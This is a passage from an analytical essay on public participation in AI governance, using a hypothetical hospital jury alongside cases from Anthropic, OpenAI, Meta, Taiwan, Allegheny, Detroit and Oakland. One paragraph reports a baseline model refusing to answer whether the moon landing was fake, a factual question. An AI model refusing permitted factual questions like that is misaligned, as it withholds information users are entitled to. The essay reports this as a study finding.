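Tessler and colleagues also checked how minorities fared. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of the groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones, so their criticisms affected the text. But people's own views shifted towards the majority more often (in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions) than towards the minority (in 20 to 26 per cent). At the hospital, a former patient might see her concern in the final statement and still lose the vote.

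The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on several traits, and got similar results. The assembly had no witnesses or fact-finding stage, and the system does not check facts. If most jurors wrongly believed that deleting names makes a record anonymous, the system could include that mistake in a statement everyone liked.

### Whether agreement is the right target

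In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), the philosopher Alessandro Volpe objects to naming a consensus-generating machine after Habermas. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not want anyone to steer a discussion towards consensus. Volpe accepts that AI can help deliberation but sees problems with the nature and moral inclusivity of the agreement, and with the kind of rationality the system assumes. Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises his central point as a possible conflict between optimising for consensus and deliberation among people who communicate autonomously.

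In the hospital's case, all 18 jurors could endorse the statement "Patients deserve clear explanations that respect everyone's privacy", but it doesn't rule out any design setting. High endorsement can mean that good reasons changed people's minds, or that the wording was vague enough to hide the conflict.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that participants can only write and rate opinions in private, so the ward patient never hears the former patient's voice or asks her a question. The designers also controlled the agenda, since they used a language model to propose the questions and removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments.

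Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process without agreeing with all of it, and that the system should be one part of a larger procedure. In a follow-up paper, they suggest that a mediator could instead write statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". This would suit the hospital better, because the jurors could then vote on Y. The change doesn't fully answer Volpe's objection, since training a system to maximise approval still rewards statements that make Y look small. The objection is weaker if the system only writes drafts and the jurors argue over them face to face.

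More recent work supports the worry about vagueness. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, built a public website where an AI agent interviews a user, then writes opinions and ranks statements on her behalf. They compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two AI judges to score the results. The website's own method was best at producing statements that the agents would recognise as representing their users, but the judges gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed sharply about how well that model's statements represented people, so it is unclear how much being specific reduces representativeness.

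The agents were also poor substitutes for their users. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. Users could correct their agents at any time, but only eight of the 91 who had submitted opinions did. A hospital that let agents stand in for former patients might get thousands of similar opinions and mistake the lack of corrections for approval.

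Other evidence from 2026 on AI mediators is mixed. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided money between charities, and people felt as satisfied and as well heard without an AI facilitator as with one. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested help for junior members who disagreed with senior ones. The juniors' average psychological safety score was 4.25 without help and 3.17 with AI mediation, though scores varied widely. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that AI summaries tend to smooth over disagreement and lose uncommon views. Zaghouani proposes that each statement give extra weight to minority concerns and list the conflicts it leaves unresolved. Participants would also be able to challenge any clause and veto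 the result.

### Protecting people who would lose the vote

A minority veto can protect a small group that would lose under any counting rule. The hospital could let the two jurors with sensitive conditions block any setting that exposes people like them more than setting D does. A veto makes sense here because a leak cannot be undone, but it always favours whatever happens if nobody agrees. In this case that is D, under which only 20 per cent of ward patients understand their scores. To reduce this drawback, the hospital could require the two jurors to give reasons, and allow the developer a month to meet their objection, perhaps by keeping rare diseases out of the past cases.

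Alternatively, the hospital could treat some rights as fixed limits and, before the vote, remove any setting that breaches them. Each limit should apply to every group as well as to the average. Setting E exposes 24 of the 60,000 former patients, or four in 10,000. If 12 of the 24 were among the 1,200 people with a seriously damaging diagnosis, the rate for that group would be 100 in 10,000, compared with about two in 10,000 for everyone else. A limit of ten in 10,000 for any group would rule out E, even though its average is below that limit. The jury's majority should not set the limit alone, because the limit is meant to restrain that majority. The law or an independent ethics committee could set it instead.

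The hospital may also be able to use different settings for different people. Doctors could see more detail than patients take home, and patients who find explanations upsetting could decline them. Setting A could draw its past cases only from former patients who volunteered, which would remove much of the conflict over showing one person's case to another. But some choices apply to everybody. The developer trains one model, so it can't easily use private training only for the people who want it. A ward patient also can't simply choose her own level of detail if other people bear the risk. Even a list of people who refused to share their cases would be sensitive, since it might include many with something to hide.

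Finally, the jury should record dissent. A published vote of 12 to 6, with the minority's reasons, represents the jury's views more honestly than a statement that everyone could sign. If the six think the true exposure from E is above eight in 10,000, the hospital can also agree to reopen the decision if later tests prove them right.

### One jury under different rules

Suppose the hospital's 18 jurors rank the four settings as follows:

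| Jurors | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 7 ward patients | A, E, D, F |
| 1 ward patient and 4 former patients | E, D, A, F |
| 4 former patients and both jurors with sensitive conditions | D, E, F, A |

A wins under plurality voting, with seven first choices to D's six and E's five. E wins in head-to-head votes, beating A by 11 to 7, D by 12 to 6 and F by 18 to 0. Under A, 4,000 patients a year would understand their scores and an attacker could identify 240 former patients. Under E, 3,000 patients a year would understand their scores and an attacker could identify 24 former patients. With the same juror preferences, switching from plurality to head-to-head voting would therefore mean that 1,000 fewer ward patients a year understand their scores and that an attacker could identify 216 fewer former patients.

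A third common rule selects yet another setting, D. Under this rule, the hospital repeatedly eliminates the setting with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. It eliminates F first and then E, whose five supporters move to D. D then beats A by 11 to 7.

Head-to-head voting seems the best rule here, because most jurors prefer E to A and most prefer E to D, while A would lose to both. The hospital might also require two-thirds of jurors to support any increase in exposure above D. E would just meet that requirement with 12 votes, but if one of those jurors opposed it, D would stay in place. The jurors should agree on the voting rule and any two-thirds requirement before they rank the settings, because once the rankings are known, supporters of A, D and E can each point to a reasonable rule that makes their setting win.

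## What companies and public agencies did with the input they collected

Counting the jurors' votes gives the hospital a recommendation, but patients benefit only if the developer then changes the model. AI companies and public agencies have asked thousands of people for their views, and it is possible to trace roughly how much of that input reached a working system:

| Case | Who set the question | Who took part | What they wanted | What changed | Who had the final say |
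|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic and a non-profit | 1,002 US adults | Objective, accessible answers | An experimental model, and one principle in a later product | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Mostly existing policy, with looser limits on some speech | Some wording in OpenAI's rules | OpenAI |
| Meta, 2022 and 2023 | Meta, with outside advisers | Over 6,000 people, then about 1,500 | Action on harassment, and chatbots that are open about using data | Meta said the results would inform its work | Meta |
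| Taiwan, 2023 | The digital ministry and a research centre | 403 online voters, and workshops of mostly expert participants | Training, help for workers, clear rules | General policy advice | The government |
| Allegheny County, from 2014 | The county | Mostly professionals | Answers about data sharing | No recorded change to the tool | The county |
| Detroit, 2020 | The city, through a vote on a police contract | Residents and civil rights groups | An end to facial recognition | The contract continued, and a later law added a public hearing | The city council |
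| Oakland, from 2016 | City law | A commission of nine volunteers | Evidence and limits on surveillance | Police need approval for new technology | The city council |

Several of these consultations touched on privacy, but none asked people how much privacy they would give up so that someone else could get an explanation.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written set of principles. In 2023, it had a model compare possible answers using instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and used these comparisons to train the finished model. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public for an alternative set of principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) say they believe the resulting model was the first language model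 tuned on principles from a public process.

According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which assumed that there would be a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. A similar filter at the hospital would exclude many former patients, who have no reason to know that the model exists.

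Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive remarks. They also removed requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model could not report anything. Removing these requests was reasonable, but a company that considered only what its training method could handle would never learn that people wanted a different kind of product.

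To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, whose members tended to vote alike. It then multiplied the estimated chance that a member of each group would agree with a statement, s:

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

The public constitution took the highest-scoring statements until it contained 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, which meant a statement needed a score of about 0.72. Multiplying the groups' levels of support to get the score prevents a large group from simply outvoting a small one. If group A contained 90 per cent of participants and all of them supported a statement, but only 40 per cent of group B did, 94 per cent of participants would be in favour, but the statement would score 0.4 and be left out.

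Suppose the hospital used this method, and ward patients and former patients formed the two groups (the percentages are invented):

| Statement | Ward patients who agree | Former patients who agree | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Explain scores in plain language" | 95% | 92% | 0.87 | Yes |
| "Show patients similar past cases" | 90% | 30% | 0.27 | No |
| "Never show one patient's case to another" | 30% | 90% | 0.27 | No |

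The hospital would adopt the statement that hardly anyone disputes but have no rule about past cases, so the developer would decide how to handle them. Group-aware consensus is a good way to find common ground, but it leaves a real trade-off to whoever had the power to settle it before. It also protects only groups that vote differently from others in large enough numbers for the software to detect, so four people with a rare disease would be counted as part of a larger group.

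About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed almost identically in language and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability. It was also more likely to answer controversial questions that had a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

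These are real effects on a system, which few consultations can show. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution, and lower bias doesn't show that the model did what participants asked. A hospital could more easily check whether its model reflects what participants asked for, because it can test whether the installed model exposes four or forty former patients in 10,000.

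The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic did not replace Claude's constitution with the public one. But when it released the Claude 3 models in 2024, it reported adding one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

Anthropic has since written a much longer constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the document as the company's own vision of Claude's values and behaviour. *Claude’s Constitution* credits many people "at Anthropic and beyond", as well as several Claude models, and describes the text as the final authority on that vision. The company also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Many wanted more time for life outside work. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page explains that the team behind such research uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour. A study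 of this size can reveal needs that the company had missed, but participants described their hopes and fears rather than choosing between rules. They were also all users, so the study excluded people who are affected by Claude but don't use it.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. The grants paid for tools and research, and OpenAI announced in advance that the experiments would not bind its decisions.

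In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to incorporate public views into the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and gave reasons, without reading the Spec itself. OpenAI had chosen prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time.

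That figure probably overstates how well the written rules matched public opinion. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. OpenAI also points out that the reasoning model had been trained on data about human preferences, which may partly explain its agreement with people. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness and lower on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

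OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested changes to the Spec and tested which changes increased agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, such as how people wanted an AI model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, so it could not be sure it had understood their views.

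OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, gives examples. One adopted change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic, including a particular politician. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular readers, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A large share wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed to work on safeguards first.

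Two months later, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adults, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision against public criticism (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The participants had asked for this, but OpenAI had already intended to allow it and had commercial reasons to do so, so outsiders cannot tell whether the participants' views made any difference. The refusal on tailored political content is more informative, because OpenAI gave a reason that people can examine and dispute.

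OpenAI acknowledges that participants compared the answers to each prompt without weighing trade-offs between principles, so someone could support erotica without considering children's safety. The company also warns that public input is less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. This protects important safety rules from being changed by a survey of 1,000 people, but it also gives the public the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

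OpenAI has kept this arrangement. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change and a broad group of staff approves the final text, with public consultation as one source of feedback. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company describes its role as writing the Spec, setting the boundaries and training models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

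### Meta's forums

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used a more deliberative method, running large online deliberative polls with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The first, in 2022, brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Safety conflicted with privacy, because a company has to monitor what people do in private virtual rooms to catch harassment there. Support for letting platforms use video from these rooms grew during the discussions.

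In 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed generative AI. Most accepted that a chatbot could use their past conversations to improve its answers as long as it told them. This is fairly close to the hospital's problem, since it combines privacy with openness. But the chatbot's users got better answers in return for their data, while a former patient gets nothing back.

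Meta chose the subjects and promised to take the results into account, which left it free to follow only the recommendations that suited it. Stanford later organised a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for people, with several technology companies. Having several companies involved makes it harder for any one of them to steer the questions. It also makes it harder to check whether anyone follows the recommendations, because no particular company is responsible for acting on advice to a whole industry.

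### Taiwan's assemblies

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned a research centre to run what it called alignment assemblies in 2023. Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance* reports that 403 people cast 8,591 votes on Polis. Two workshops then discussed the results in six groups, covering subjects such as copyright, open data and the government's own use of AI. Most workshop participants had a professional background in new technology, which made the discussion better informed but weakens the organisers' claim that the process guaranteed representation. The workshops called for training, support for workers in threatened occupations and clearer regulation. Few people would object to these proposals, and the account does not name a law or system that changed as a result.

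A second assembly in 2024 had a narrower subject and a clearer outcome. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, and 447 people discussed what to do about online fraud, including advertisements that used fake videos of celebrities. They supported requiring platforms to verify who paid for an advertisement and to share liability for losses. That summer, Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law with similar requirements. The government was already under pressure to act, so the assembly may have affected the details more than the decision. Still, the proposal to verify who paid for an advertisement was specific enough for a legislature to enact and an inspector to check, unlike "support continuous learning."

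### How records can filter out refusal

All these organisers decided in advance what kind of answer they could use. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that this explains why public agencies so often consult people and then deploy a system largely unchanged. An agency can account only for the input it has recorded, and it usually fixes the categories before anyone speaks. Staff can easily record attendance, questions about data security and suggestions for improvement, but they have no category for a demand that the system should not exist. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap, drawing on the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify the societies they govern. They think this happens even when every official is sincere.

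At the hospital, a feedback form might ask whether explanations contain too little detail, too much or about the right amount. A former patient writes "You had no right to use my record", and an analyst leaves her out because she has not answered the question. The hospital then reports, accurately, that 70 per cent of respondents were satisfied with the level of detail, but its report omits the strongest objection.

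Pandey and Saxena looked for this pattern in 22 documents, eight about Allegheny County in Pennsylvania and seven each about Detroit and Oakland. These included contracts, police policies, evaluations, ordinances and some material from community groups. Both researchers coded every document for five features: whether residents appeared in their own words, what officials called residents' input, how officials justified decisions, where in the document residents' views appeared, and what residents had said elsewhere that was missing from the document.

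The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when somebody calls the county's hotline. The county, which began using it in 2016, wrote that "Community engagement has been a priority for the County throughout the project" and listed six meetings. Its evaluators listed the outside stakeholders as staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents shows that families whose records the tool uses took part.

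People at these meetings did raise privacy, asking whether the tool would collect or share new data about families. Presenters answered that it used only data the county already collected and owned. The hospital could say the same about its former patients' data. The answer is true, but it does not address whether people who gave information for one purpose accept its use for another. In separate research, affected families objected to treating poverty as a sign of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena found no official document showing that the county had considered this objection, even to reject it. The county's ethics reviewers argued that not using the most accurate tool available would be ethically troubling, which assumes that the county should be scoring families at all.

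Detroit residents objected publicly and at length to police use of facial recognition. The police had bought the software in 2017 without public input or the council's approval and added it to Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. When the council considered extending the contract in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty told members that the city was using racially biased technology against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilmember who voted for the extension replied, in effect, that victims of crime wanted the police to have every possible tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that this turned a claim about racial injustice into one preference among several, which the council could outvote.

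The council passed an ordinance in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. But it makes an exception for "exigent circumstances" and lets the police define them. Petty, who had campaigned for years, predicted that repeated extensions would undermine the rule.

### Why Oakland did better

Oakland's rules followed a successful campaign against a surveillance centre at the city's port. The city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, and its ordinance now requires the police to get the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. The council must first consider the commission's recommendation and find that "the benefits to the community of the surveillance technology outweigh the costs". Unlike Allegheny County, which consulted people and then reported on it, Oakland makes consultation a legal requirement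 before the police can acquire the technology.

Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions behind this difference. The power to refuse existed in law before any particular proposal was made. The commission was independent of the police. The police had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove it was harmful. The police also had to report every year on how they used it. Residents had won all four conditions through political organising, much as Scandinavian unions had given early participatory design its influence.

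A lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had failed to give Oakland's commission documents it had requested. The nine commissioners were volunteers with no full-time staff, so they struggled to find out whether anyone was obeying the rules. Pandey and Saxena describe Oakland as having a "binding no", but the commission only makes recommendations, and the power to refuse belongs to the elected council. The ordinance therefore moved the decision from the police to the council, not to the people under surveillance. That is still a large improvement on Detroit's original contract, which no elected body had approved.

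### What documents cannot show

Official documents are better evidence of what an agency chose to write down than of what happened. A mother whose family the tool had scored might have attended one of Allegheny's meetings without appearing in the minutes, and an engineer might have dropped a variable after a complaint that nobody recorded. Pandey and Saxena answer that interviews can overstate participation, because officials may sincerely believe they engaged the community even when they did not. The obvious solution is to use both documents and interviews, and to ask residents as well.

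It is also hard to show through document analysis that the records *caused* the outcome. Detroit's council heard Petty's objection in her own words and voted to extend the contract anyway. Better minutes would probably not have changed any votes. The council's priorities seem enough to explain the decision, and the record merely reflects them. The argument that records shaped the outcome fits Allegheny better, where the agenda had no place for families' main objection.

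The evidence is uneven. Pandey and Saxena aimed to include one community document for each city or county, but their list has none for Allegheny, so the community objection there comes from an academic study outside their 22 documents. Their account of Detroit's vote relies on a local radio station's report. They also give little weight to a change that came before the vote. In 2019, after months of criticism, Detroit's police commissioners banned live facial recognition and limited searches of still images to serious crimes. This restricted what officers could do, though campaigners who wanted abolition could fairly call it inadequate.

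Pandey and Saxena say they would be proved wrong by a public AI system over which a well-designed participatory process gave the community real control without any outside legal authority, but they found no such case. The reform of US kidney allocation, in which older patients' objections changed the formula, comes close, but federal law against age discrimination strengthened those patients' position. All three cases are American and had organised opposition. Where nobody is free to campaign, the filtering might be worse, or officials might not consult the public at all.

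### How common consultation is

The three cases were chosen for their differences, so they cannot show what is typical. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues analysed 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory AI and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. Most projects consulted people about particular details of a system but did not let them make the main design decisions. The researchers they interviewed often wanted to share more power but lacked the time or money.

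The review describes the field as it stood in 2023, and Pandey and Saxena still treated it as the most comprehensive survey three years later. It covers published research, so it contains little about commercial products, whose developers have less reason to write papers about participation and may well consult less.

Consultation is sometimes enough, for example when the hospital only wants to know whether patients can read the print on an explanation sheet. It becomes a problem when an organisation consults people about a detail and then claims they support the whole system.

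### Remedies that organisers have tried

A duty to respond requires the organiser to answer each recommendation and give reasons for any it rejects. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has accepted such a duty towards its permanent citizens' assemblies since 2019. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily when it published the proposals it had declined. Participants can challenge a written reason. If the developer rejects setting E because "retraining is too expensive", the jurors can point out that E needs no retraining. But the duty does not stop the developer from giving a poor reason and proceeding as planned.

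Pandey and Saxena would go further and treat silence as a failure that the agency must correct. They argue that people who repeatedly describe a serious harm and get no real answer are harmed again, because being answered helps sustain a person's sense that she can act. Petty's exhaustion is consistent with this, but one campaigner's remark can't show that people in general are affected this way, and the duty to answer is worth having even without that evidence.

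In an advance commitment, the organiser says what it will do with the result before knowing what the result is. Huang and colleagues promised participants only that their rules would be used to train a chatbot, and then trained one. In 2019 President Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly of 150 citizens "without filter". He rejected three of the 149 proposals it delivered, and his government later weakened many others. A promise that covers every possible recommendation is hard to keep. The hospital could instead promise to install whichever of settings A, D and E the jury chooses, since it already knows it can afford all three. For F, which needs a new model, it could separately promise to get a price and publish it.

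Oakland has tried scheduled review through its annual reports. Unlike the other two remedies, scheduled review addresses the risk that a developer will follow a recommendation in January and reverse it in June. Oakland's experience suggests that the reviewers need paid staff and a right to documents. Otherwise the police, or the hospital's developer, can defeat the review by replying slowly.

### A ledger of who changed what

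*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a more ambitious remedy called a participation ledger, a permanent, machine-readable record that links each contribution to the change it produced. Suppose the hospital's jurors ask that explanation sheets never show a past case whose diagnosis is shared by fewer than 50 former patients. The ledger would store the request, the resulting change to the software and a test that tries to produce a sheet showing such a case. The developer would have to rerun the test on every new version. If an update brought the rare cases back, the test would fail and everyone with access to the ledger would know.

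The ledger also includes "capability vouchers", which would let chosen community representatives restrict or pause a feature within limits the organisation had accepted beforehand. "Participation credits", the other addition, would pay people when tests they contributed remained useful. For example, a former patient who thought of the rare-disease test might earn something each time it revealed a fault.

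Mushkani based the design on documents from four urban AI projects, most of them in Montréal. The documents recorded participation mainly as narrative that was hard to connect to later versions of a system. So far he has checked only that the record's format works, which shows that people could build a ledger but not that organisations would follow it. The vouchers would still depend on the hospital or a contract for enforcement.

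The repeatable tests seem the most useful part, and the hospital could adopt them without the rest. They suit requests about measurable behaviour, but a juror who thinks the hospital should not use the model at all cannot express that as a test of the next version. By Pandey and Saxena's argument, a more detailed ledger might therefore filter out her objection even more efficiently. They want agencies to publish demands not to deploy a system along with other dissent, which suggests a partial solution. The hospital could give such demands their own category in the ledger and require its board to answer them before each contract renewal.

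A ledger would also create a privacy problem, because it records who took part, in what role and on what terms, and past entries are hard to alter by design. An entry showing that a woman joined the jury in a seat for people with sensitive conditions would reveal almost as much as the leak she came to prevent. The hospital would need to store names separately, under a code that only an independent body could match to a person, and let her withdraw her name without deleting the test she had contributed.
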